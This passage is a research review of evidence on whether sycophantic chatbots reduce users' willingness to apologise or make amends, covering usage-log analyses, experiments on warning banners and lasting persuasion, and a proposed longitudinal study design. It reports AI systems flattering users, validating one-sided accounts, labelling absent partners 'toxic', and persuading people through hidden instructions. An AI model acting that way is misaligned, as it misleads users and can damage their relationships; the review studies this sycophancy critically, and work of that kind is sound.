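Benchmarks use posts that researchers chose, so they can't show how often users receive unwarranted approval. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude. In about 6% of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

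The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to an idea's merit and spoke frankly. This covers more than whether Claude wrongly excused someone. Many people who ask about relationships have done nothing wrong, so the rate among those who owe an apology could be well above or below 25%.

The classifier also read only the user's side. If Tom leaves out the secret he told, the classifier rates a sympathetic reply as proportionate, though Dana might call it sycophantic.

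Anthropic had newer models write the next reply in real conversations where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were significantly less sycophantic, including in conversations about relationships. Because the test used conversations where earlier versions had failed, it doesn't measure how often the newer models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

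Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, or lead the user to hand over to the AI either moral judgements or decisions that depend on personal values. The most common severe problem, a high potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. All three problems were concentrated in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle.

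They found that Claude sometimes acted as a moral arbiter, calling a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommending what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user. Such verdicts could encourage users to blame the other person even if Claude never praised the users' own behaviour. In the experiment on blame, however, one conversation with an affirming AI did not detectably increase it.

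In other conversations, Claude wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some later regretted this and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The same could happen with an apology. If Tom sends Dana an apology that Claude wrote, a study that counts apologies will count it as making amends, though he may not mean it and she may notice. So researchers should ask who wrote the message.

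### Why conversation logs can't show cause

Suppose the logs showed that people whom Claude had told "your partner is toxic" were more likely to end the relationship without apologising. Claude's verdict might have caused this, but people in bad relationships probably write harsher accounts of their partners, receive harsher verdicts and leave more often whatever Claude says. Without random assignment, researchers can't use the logs to separate the two explanations.

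Logs also don't show most of what happens after the chat. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for harm because they usually couldn't observe what users did next. They know about the regretted messages only because some users came back and said so. Users who were happy with the result, or who regretted it but didn't tell Claude, left no such record, so nobody can calculate what share of users regretted following the advice.

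Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model. They point out that different people may have started to send feedback, or that users may have come to trust AI more.

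### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways on a decision closer together. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary chatbots may do little harm. The experiment covered 30 decisions, including investing in a fund, forecasting a company's earnings and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

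The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered users more than it criticised them in every task, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the side they were leaning towards. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the two sides' final choices from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.81. The more sycophantic version, which raised supporting arguments 77% of the time, left the gap at 1.00.

A biased adviser can still be informative. If 38% of its arguments go against the user, some of them may be new to the user. In tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did, which suggests that the arguments the chatbot left out mattered more than its flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first inclination than people who used it less, perhaps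 because they had learned to discount its approval.

The average effect may be smaller than it first appears. Three tasks had only two possible answers, and even random switching between them brings opposite groups closer together. When the researchers replaced those answers with ratings of how certain people were, the ordinary chatbot's overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

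The effect was not significantly different in the eight tasks that raised moral or social questions. In some of these, being selfish left another person with less real money, which makes them somewhat like deciding whether to apologise. Those tasks also measured choices with real consequences, while the live chat measured only intentions.

But a quarrel differs from these tasks in ways that could reverse the result:

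- Participants hadn't yet done anything they needed to defend, but Tom has already told Dana's secret.
- The chatbot received an accurate description of the task, but it would hear only Tom's side of the quarrel.
- Giving a stranger less than $3 costs little on either side. Apologising to Dana could be embarrassing, and not apologising could end the friendship.

The missing facts may matter most, because they leave the chatbot with less to add than it would have in a decision about money. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that approval may have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identity.

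Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions with each version, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 7% and 10% with the two flattering versions, and 4% with the default version. This pattern is consistent with criticism, rather than approval, accounting for much of the live-chat result, though the overall difference in confidence was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

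The experiments by Cheng and colleagues included neither an uninstructed chatbot nor a group without a chat. A direct test could borrow Conlon and Schwardmann's method by asking people whether they leaned towards or against making amends, then randomly assigning them to an ordinary chatbot, an affirming one or no chat. If the ordinary chatbot makes people who lean against apologizing more willing to apologize, it does some good despite its flattery. If it makes them less willing, the live-chat result carries over.

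### Four banners above the same chatbot

People might resist approval better if they knew the chatbot tends to approve. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the affirming AI from the live chat. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, which differed only in the banner above the chat:

- no banner;
- a basic notice: "This chatbot is AI, not human";
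- a flattery warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the flattery warning plus a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. This fits the earlier finding that advice influenced people about equally whether it was labeled as written by an AI or a human. The table compares each of the three banners with no banner, in Cohen's d, with 95% intervals in brackets for the last two outcomes.

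| Outcome | Basic notice | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morality | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Self-perceived rightness | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
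| Repair intention | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence. They suggest that the AI may still influence people because they feel understood, a feeling that no warning banner reduced, or because they assume that flattery works only on others.

The two flattery warnings changed perceived objectivity by −0.11, which was statistically significant, and rightness by −0.08 and −0.09, which was not. These effects are almost the same size, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings affect perceptions more than self-judgement.

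The researchers had also set a stricter test in advance. They would conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if its interval ruled out an improvement (lower rightness or higher repair intention) of 0.15 or more. For rightness, neither flattery warning passes, because the intervals allow improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings might still make people slightly less sure they were right. For repair intention, the basic notice and the harm warning pass, but the plain flattery warning doesn't.

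The bigger limitation is that the experiment had no group that used a non-sycophantic AI, so it can't show how much influence there was for the banners to remove. If the influence was as large as in the live chat, where the effects were 0.63 on rightness and 0.26 on repair intention, a warning could have removed up to about a third of the first effect and two thirds of the second. If the affirming AI has little effect compared with a neutral one, there may have been almost nothing to remove.

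A better experiment would test an affirming AI and a neutral one, each with and without a banner warning about flattery. A useful warning should shrink the difference between the AIs. If affirmation lowers repair intention by 0.26 and the warning halves that drop, the study would need about 1,850 people in each of the four groups, or 7,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the warning's effect.

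### Warnings that work against persuasion

Warnings can reduce an AI's influence in other settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warning people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut political persuasion by about half, without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), disclosing an AI's manipulative tactics reduced how much people's beliefs shifted and led them to rate the AI as much less ethical (d = −0.85).

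Merely telling people that the speaker is an AI does much less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 with one. Almost everyone remembered the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. The experiment ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion, as the paper's subtitle states.

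A warning about motives may work because people can respond by keeping the opinion they already have. That doesn't help against flattery, which often supports that opinion. If Tom is inclined to believe he did nothing wrong, ignoring the chatbot leaves him with the same belief. He needs a reason to doubt himself, such as Dana's account of the dinner, and a warning banner doesn't give him one.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

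California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. This disclosure resembles the basic notice that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, though the law is meant to prevent people from mistaking software for a person, not to make them apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite New York's S9051B, a bill from the 2025–2026 session that, according to its title, prohibits AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Restricting what a chatbot does could reduce flattery even if users ignore warnings, but lawmakers would first have to define when approval is excessive.

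## Judging how long the effect lasts

Participants in the live-chat experiment rated their own conduct soon after the AI had finished approving or disapproving of it, and nobody asked them again the next day. To find out how long the effect lasts, researchers have to answer three separate questions:

- Does the effect of one conversation persist? Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, and Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, surveyed people again two to three weeks after a single session.
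- Does repeated use add to the effect? The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested this with an affirming AI. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied five days of conversations with chatbots that knew more or less about the user.
- Does the effect fade when use stops? None of these four studies reports a survey of people who had used an affirming AI for weeks and then stopped.

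None of the four reports whether anyone made amends either.

Each question needs its own answer, as this invented example shows. Suppose one conversation with an affirming AI lowers people's intention to make amends by 0.2 points compared with a neutral AI.

| What happens | After the first conversation | After three weeks of use | A month after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each effect fades, but the next conversation renews it | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
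| The first conversation has a lasting effect and later ones add nothing | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Effects add up, then fade | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Effects add up and last | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A study that surveys people only while they are using the AI can show whether effects add up. It can't show whether they last.

### Moral judgements two weeks after a chat

Teng and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. The scale ran from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each one, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. In the other four, it talked about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.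 Participants then rated the behaviour again, and 47 of them rated it a third time 14 to 16 days later.

The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

| Scenarios | First rating | Right after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rated above 5, chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
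| First rated below 5, chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control, chatbot talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was still present two weeks later. The ratings didn't change significantly between the end of the chat and the follow-up, although the paper describes the effect as growing stronger over that time.

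The weakness is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and ratings tend to move that way even without a chatbot. Someone who gives the manager an 8 may have been in a stern mood or misjudged the scale, and will probably give a slightly lower rating next time. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It hardly shows in the control row because that row combines high and low ratings, whose average starts near the midpoint, so the upward and downward drifts mostly cancel out.

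A rough formula gives the rating to expect two weeks later if the chatbot had no lasting effect:

later control average + r × (first rating − first control average)

Here r is the correlation between two ratings of the same scenario made two weeks apart. If we assume r is 0.75, scenarios that start at 7.48 should end at 5.38 + 0.75 × (7.48 − 5.58), or about 6.81, which is what the study found. Scenarios that start at 3.19 should end at about 3.6, but they ended at 4.67, and r would have to be as low as 0.3 to explain that. Regression to the mean could therefore account for the entire two-week shift towards leniency, which is the direction an affirming chatbot would push users. It probably doesn't account for all of the shift towards strictness.

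Teng and colleagues address this objection in their supplement by splitting the control scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. From the first rating to the one right after the chat, ratings changed only for the scenarios the chatbot had discussed, which is good evidence that the immediate effect was real. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, ratings fell for the control scenarios that had started above 5 (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted.

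But the same results could appear even if the effect hadn't lasted. Suppose two scenarios both start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one to 7.0, where it stays. The other, a control, is still at 7.5 five minutes later because people remember their first answer, but it drifts down to 7.0 over the next two weeks. Both of the supplement's comparisons would come out as they did, yet the chatbot would have made no difference to the final rating. To rule this out, we would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last with the change in control scenarios that started equally high, and the supplement doesn't report that comparison.

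Participants also didn't discuss the scenario in the control rounds. Five minutes of thinking about the manager might change a person's rating even if the chatbot didn't try to persuade them.

The study's conversations also differ from a chat about a user's own quarrel. The chatbot had instructions to persuade and usually argued against the participant's first opinion, whereas an affirming chatbot tends to support what the user already thinks. Participants were judging other people's acts, so they had no reason to defend themselves.

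Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot shifted these ratings right after the chat, but two weeks later the overall difference from the control scenarios was no longer significant (p = 0.62). People may judge an act differently without changing their view of what should follow from it. Even if Tom felt for weeks that he was right to tell Dana's secret, he might still decide to apologise.

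Teng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's conformity to the opinions of others lasted no more than three days. If live-chat participants were mostly repeating the AI's verdict, the effect on them might disappear as quickly. But students who had written a one-sided account of a quarrel still leaned towards that side two weeks later. The effect could therefore last longer if the AI changes Tom's own account of what happened than if it gives him a verdict to repeat.

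### Acting on a chatbot's advice

A conversation can also have lasting consequences because people follow the chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people from a representative British sample talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

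Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The rate stayed above 60% even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse. People who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had, which gives some support for measuring intentions when researchers can't observe behaviour.

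These are self-reports, and "I followed the advice" could mean anything from moving out to going to bed earlier. The high rate in the hobby group also suggests that many people will say they followed the advice whatever they discussed.

People who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being right after the chat than people who had discussed hobbies. By the second survey this difference had disappeared, but most of those who had discussed a problem said they had already acted on the advice.

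What Tom does may therefore depend a lot on the chatbot's advice. He may well write to Dana that evening if it suggests doing so. But if it tells him to give her space because he doesn't owe her an explanation, he may do that instead, and the friendship could suffer even if he no longer believes a week later that he was right. The live-chat experiment couldn't test this because its AIs suggested actions only when asked.

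Luettgau and colleagues had a language model score how sycophantic each conversation was. The overall score was not reliably related to whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis of the score's parts, people whose conversations contained more flattery followed the advice more often. But the study didn't randomly assign people to more or less sycophantic chatbots, so this may be because people who invite flattery are readier to take advice anyway.

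### Three weeks with an affirming AI

For the three-week trial, the researchers recruited a sample of 1,400 American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned people to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People with an AI had four conversations a week, of 7 to 20 turns each. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

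Before each conversation, participants chose one of 16 topics. The researchers wrote the topics about acts that might be unwise, because approving of such acts is most likely to do harm. Some acts affected another person, such as refusing to help or ending a friendship, and others affected the participant, such as neglecting sleep. The trial therefore covered conduct relevant to a study of amends. But it wasn't designed to follow one quarrel over time, so it can't show what happens if Tom brings up Dana every night.

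Of the people assigned to an AI, 15.7% did not complete all 12 sessions. Dropout did not differ significantly between conditions, so it probably didn't distort the comparison between the AIs.

The table compares the affirming AI with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean higher scores with the affirming AI.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | 0.19 | 0.034 |
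| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Self-rating compared with the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Self-rating compared with specific people in one's life | 0.11 | 0.080 |

By the end of the trial, people who used the affirming AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask someone close to them. Affirmation accounts for only part of this, because the gap between asking the AI and asking someone close was only slightly wider among people who used the neutral AI.

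This difference appeared early and persisted through all three weeks. In the invented table of time courses, it fits both rows in which repeated use adds nothing. Distinguishing them would require a survey after people stopped using the AI, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* doesn't describe one. The paper leaves open whether the effects would intensify or level off over months or years.

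Participants felt more understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and the increase was steeper with the affirming version than with the neutral one. Their other ratings after each session, such as their mood and how certain they felt, stayed flat or declined slightly.

Certainty is the trial's closest measure to self-perceived rightness. People who talked with the affirming AI felt more certain of their own perspective than those who talked with the challenging AI, but not significantly more than those who talked with the neutral one. If certainty behaves like rightness, much of the live chat's effect on rightness may have come from the disapproval, and 12 affirming conversations may do little to make people surer of themselves. But someone can be certain that they behaved badly, so the two ratings don't measure the same thing.

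The results on self-ratings are also fairly reassuring. Three weeks of affirmation did not greatly raise how people rated themselves against the average person (the 95% interval, estimated from the p-value, is about −0.05 to 0.17). The result was marginal when they compared themselves with specific people in their lives, so a small effect is possible there. Neither rating measured how people judged their honesty or fairness in a particular quarrel.

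Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people who used the affirming AI and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. The researchers had preregistered this outcome as exploratory, so the difference needs confirmation. Because both groups used an AI, the comparison also can't show whether affirmation lowered satisfaction or neutral replies raised it.

The researchers suggest that human company seemed less satisfying because the AI made people feel almost as understood. People with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the affirming AI, this gap was only 0.13 points, and its narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers didn't assign people to feel more or less understood, so something else may have affected both that feeling and their satisfaction. For example,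 a bad week with family might leave someone feeling less understood by them and less satisfied.

The trial's closest measure of amends was whether people intended to act on the AI's advice. Those with the affirming AI had stronger intentions to do so than either of the other AI groups, although its advice was less considerate of other people. If they followed that advice, repeated affirmation could reduce amends without making anyone feel more in the right. The paper lists whether people acted on the advice among its secondary measures, but its main text gives no results for this and mentions no measure of apologies or amends.

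### Whether other people correct the effect

How long the effect lasts also depends on what people do after the chat. Tom might feel vindicated on Monday, then tell his sister about it on Tuesday and hear from her that he owes Dana an apology. The team that ran the trial also ran smaller studies, which help predict whether he would talk to his sister.

In one study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much they would want various kinds of support from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ between the two.

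In the 391-person experiment, the affirming AI gave people more recognition, emotional support (d = 0.54), and confidence about what to do next (d = 0.39) than the neutral one did. Its practical advice seemed no better (d = 0.07). It therefore offered more of the support that people mainly seek from friends and family.

In the 592-person experiment, the affirming AI left people feeling more strongly that they had already talked about their situation enough (d = 0.26 across all participants, and 0.29 among those who would normally have asked a friend or relative). If Tom feels he has discussed Dana enough, he may never tell his sister, and nobody will challenge the chatbot's view. During the three-week trial, though, people with the affirming AI spent about as much time with others as people with the neutral one. They may still have talked less with friends about their own conduct, but the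 paper doesn't report this.

People may also keep choosing the AI that affirms them. In the choice study, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three AIs, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. People who picked the challenging AI more often called it the most objective.

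Three turns are a short trial, and people might tire of constant agreement after a month. But if they keep preferring it, many users will have another affirming conversation before the effect of the last one has worn off, so even a short-lived effect could be present most of the time.

### When the chatbot remembers

The AIs in the three-week trial didn't remember earlier conversations, but a chatbot that does could carry Tom's one-sided account of Dana into the next one. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, tested chatbot memory but not sycophancy. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no personal information.

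Most changes occurred with all three chatbots. Participants felt about 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each session, on a 7-point scale, and found it more competent and useful. They became more willing to act on its advice. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to turn to AI for care or friendship, or to share intimate information with it. Memory made little difference to most of these results.

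The study's measure of self-perception was self-efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can handle difficult problems themselves. Self-efficacy didn't differ between the three groups. This is weak evidence about how people judge their own conduct morally, because a person can feel capable of solving problems and still know they treated a friend badly.

After the five days, people who had used the chatbot with memory or the one with no personal information were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile were about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using such a profile seems more like a machine and so replaces people less easily, but they didn't test this explanation.

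Because everyone used an AI, the study can't separate the effects of talking to a chatbot from those of answering the same questions again. It also ended on the fifth day, when participants planned a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. The instructions listed an apology as one outcome they might hope for, but the researchers didn't ask later whether the conversation took place.

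### Whether apologies are delayed or lost

These studies don't show whether a drop in willingness to apologise lasts even until the next day. The experiments that measured repair intention did so right after one conversation, and the longer studies reported other outcomes. The 1,099-person study of blame, by the same team as the three-week trial, also covered only a single conversation.

The trial gives some reason to doubt that each chat further weakens people's intention to make amends. The effects on how people relate to others were small, and the shift in where they seek advice didn't grow after it first appeared. But apologies could follow a different pattern, because the trial measured general habits and feelings, while a person usually decides whether to apologise for a particular act.

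An effect that lasts only a few days can still have permanent consequences. Suppose Tom was about to phone Dana to apologize, but a chatbot convinces him that he did nothing wrong. A few days later, he changes his mind. If Dana accepts his apology then, the chatbot has only delayed it. But if she has already decided that he doesn't care and blocked his number, the damage remains even though Tom no longer believes what the chatbot told him.

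Suppose 100 people talk to a neutral AI and another 100 talk to an affirming one. Within a week, 40 people in the neutral group and 30 in the affirming group apologise. If both totals reach 50 two months later, the AI's approval only delayed some apologies. If the totals are instead 50 and 40, it prevented ten apologies, or at least delayed them for two months. In either case, people's ratings of how right they were could have returned to normal.

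## Designing a longitudinal study that could settle the question

To find out whether a chatbot's approval delays apologies, prevents them or does neither, researchers need to follow people from a quarrel until they have made amends or given up on doing so. The best way is to recruit people who have just hurt someone, randomly assign each person to an AI style, and survey them for three months. Other designs answer questions this one can't, but some can easily give a wrong answer about apologies.

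### Four possible designs

| Design | What it can show | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise people just after a conflict and follow them for three months | Whether an AI style delays or prevents amends for that act | Thousands of people, but only an hour or two from each | Misses people who never notice that they hurt anyone |
| Assign one AI style for three months, then take it away | Whether effects build up with use and fade afterwards | About 17 hours of paid time per person, at four 20-minute sessions a week | People drop out, use other chatbots, or report different conflicts because of the AI |
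| Change the style from conversation to conversation within each person | Immediate effects on judgement and intentions | Fewer people, but a long wait while each has several conflicts | One conversation affects the next |
| Have a provider randomise model versions among consenting users | The effect of products that people really use | Little per user, but the company has to cooperate | Versions differ in many ways, and apologies happen outside the chat |

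Taking the AI away after months of use is the only direct test of whether accumulated effects fade. But researchers can't stop participants from opening ChatGPT on their own phones, and those who have got used to an affirming AI may look for another one as soon as they lose access to the study's version.

Switching the AI's style for the same participant works well for studying ratings taken right after a chat, but poorly for studying apologies. If Tom discusses Dana with an affirming AI on Monday and a neutral one on Wednesday, then phones her to apologize on Thursday, researchers can't tell which conversation influenced him. They can reduce this problem by randomly choosing a style for each new quarrel and keeping it for every chat about that quarrel.

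Few of a provider's users will have a quarrel to discuss in any given month. If 5% do, and the model's approval lowers their intention to make amends by 0.15 standard deviations, the average effect across all users is only 0.0075 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 280,000 survey responses per version. The provider would do better to randomise consenting users when they first describe a quarrel, before the model replies, and survey only those users. Outside researchers should hold the analysis plan and the data, since the provider has a commercial interest in the result.

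### Why the conflict has to come first

Suppose researchers give 1,000 people a neutral AI and another 1,000 an affirming one for three months. At the end, they ask who has had a conflict and compare how many of those people apologised. Suppose also that 200 people in each group actually hurt someone.

| | Neutral AI | Affirming AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who hurt someone | 200 | 200 |
| People who apologised | 100 | 80 |
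| True apology rate | 50% | 40% |
| People who report a conflict | 200 | 140 |
| Apology rate among people who report one | 50% | 57% |

The affirming AI prevented 20 apologies. It also persuaded 60 people that nothing worth reporting had happened, and none of them had apologised. When the researchers leave these 60 out, the affirming AI seems to make people more likely to apologise.

The bias could also go the other way. If the AI encouraged users to treat small disagreements as conflicts, the study would count more conflicts where nobody needed to apologise, and the apology rate would fall even if users made as many apologies as before.

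People differ in what they think deserves an apology. The Institute for Family Studies' *When Love Means Saying Sorry* describes a 12-day diary study in which women reported more transgressions and more apologies than men. Further survey questions suggested that men had a higher threshold for what counts as offensive. If a chatbot raised Tom's threshold, some of his worst behaviour would be missing from the data because he would no longer consider it offensive.

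Statisticians know this problem from medicine. Rubin's *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (2006) gives an artificial example of a drug that raises quality of life from 700 to 900 among patients who would survive with or without it. Some sicker patients, who average 600, survive only with the drug. Other patients, who average 800, survive only without it. Overall, treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors average 750, so comparing survivors makes a helpful drug look harmful.

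In principle, researchers could compare only the people who would report a conflict whichever AI they had, but they can't identify those people because each person gets just one AI. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes the same difficulty in vaccine trials that compare only infected people, and explains that the data may give only a range of possible answers.

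The mistake is common even among specialists. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, the researchers had controlled for something the treatment could have changed, or had used it to select participants. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove it.

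Researchers can avoid this bias by enrolling people when they report a conflict, before they use any AI in the study. Suppose 400 people report that they hurt someone, and the researchers then assign 200 to each version of the AI. The affirming version may still persuade 60 of them that nothing much happened, but they are already enrolled, so the study records that they didn't apologize. The researchers then compare 100 apologies out of 200 with 80 out of 200 in the affirming group, which is the true difference.

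Researchers could also keep the original design and count apologies among all 1,000 people in each group. That comparison is fair, but detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share who apologise would take about 3,200 people per group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% among people enrolled when they have a conflict would take about 385 per group. The comparison among everyone would also be hard to interpret if the AI changed how often people quarrelled.

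Follow-up surveys have to ask about the original quarrel. In *Examining the Longitudinal Associations between Repeated Narration of Recent Transgressions*, Blackie and McLean asked people to describe a time they had hurt their partner, and to describe it again every three months. People who had forgotten the incident could choose a new one, and only 30% to 37% said they had written about the same incident as in the previous survey. If that happened in a chatbot study, the AI could influence which quarrel people chose. Each survey should therefore show participants their first account and ask about that incident.

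This design can't show whether months of approval from an AI make people stop noticing the harm they do, because people who don't notice any harm never enrol. To study that, researchers could assign participants an AI style for months and have both members of a pair report conflicts every week. A conflict would then be recorded even if only one of them noticed it.

### Finding recent quarrels

Researchers could enrol a large panel and ask its members twice a week whether they have done something that upset or hurt someone. Those who have would qualify if they could still contact the other person and hadn't yet apologised or made amends.

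The speed of enrollment would depend on who was in the panel. In *Correlates of the victim–offender overlap based on daily conflict-Level data*, 589 young adults recorded 2,015 conflicts in digital diaries over six weeks. In contrast, Jensen, Rauer and Johnson's *Better to Forgive or to Forget?* covered 64 older married couples, and more than half the spouses reported no transgression in the past year. If a quarter of panel members had a suitable quarrel within six weeks, a study of 7,400 people would need a panel of about 30,000, or a smaller panel and more time.

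Seventy-three percent of the young adults' conflicts involved abuse. That figure comes from a study of abuse and depends on how broadly researchers define it, but it shows that abusive relationships won't be rare. Excluding the conflicts that involve abuse leaves about 540, or slightly less than one per person in six weeks.

An affirming AI could encourage an abuser, and a challenging AI could lead a victim to blame themselves. Participants should therefore answer private questions about violence, threats, fear and control before they write about the quarrel. Researchers should exclude anyone whose answers suggest abuse by either person, but still pay them for their time and give them details of support services.

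### A recommended protocol

The study would have four equal groups. Three would each talk to one of the AIs from the three-week trial (affirming, neutral or challenging), adapted to discuss one quarrel. The fourth would write about the quarrel for about as long as the chats last and get no reply. The AI or writing page would stay open for two weeks, since people often return to a quarrel that bothers them.

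Participants would write their account one evening and start the chat the next day. Overnight, two raters would check the account for signs of abuse and judge whether the writer owes an apology. Only those judged to owe one would continue, and the researchers would randomise them at the start of the chat. Anyone who apologised or lost interest overnight would leave before randomisation, so their departure couldn't bias the comparison.

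| When | What researchers collect |
|---|---|
| Baseline, the evening before | Account of the quarrel; self-perceived rightness; repair intention; discomfort; responsibility ratings; permission to contact the other person |
| Right after the chat | The same ratings again; a chance to give away part of a bonus |
| 2 days | Whether the participant has contacted the other person; any message sent |
| 2 weeks | Apologies and amends so far; messages; the ratings again; then the other person's first report |
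| 3 months | Apologies and amends since; whether the two are still in touch; the other person's second report |

The main outcome would be whether the participant had apologised or made amends within two weeks. Participants would say what they did and paste in any message, removing other people's names. Coders who don't know which group a message came from would score apology and defensiveness separately. Two weeks gives people time to act, and most are likely to answer a survey that soon. The three-month survey would show whether participants who hadn't apologised within two weeks did so later.

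If the baseline ratings make people harder to influence, they would do so in all four groups, so the study would probably underestimate the AI's effect rather than show a false one.

Each proposed explanation gets one measure:

- If approval works by relieving cognitive dissonance, discomfort about the act should fall after the chat.
- If it works as moral licence, people should give less of their bonus to an unrelated charity.
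- If it strengthens self-serving blame, they should rate the other person as more responsible.
- If the AI simply persuades people, they should repeat its arguments when they list their reasons for apologising or not.

Researchers should analyse these measures as outcomes in their own right. Controlling for discomfort to see whether the effect on apologies disappears would bring back the bias that the design avoids, because the AI may have changed the discomfort. Comparing outcomes can still rule out explanations. For example, if approval prevents apologies without reducing discomfort, dissonance is probably not the reason.

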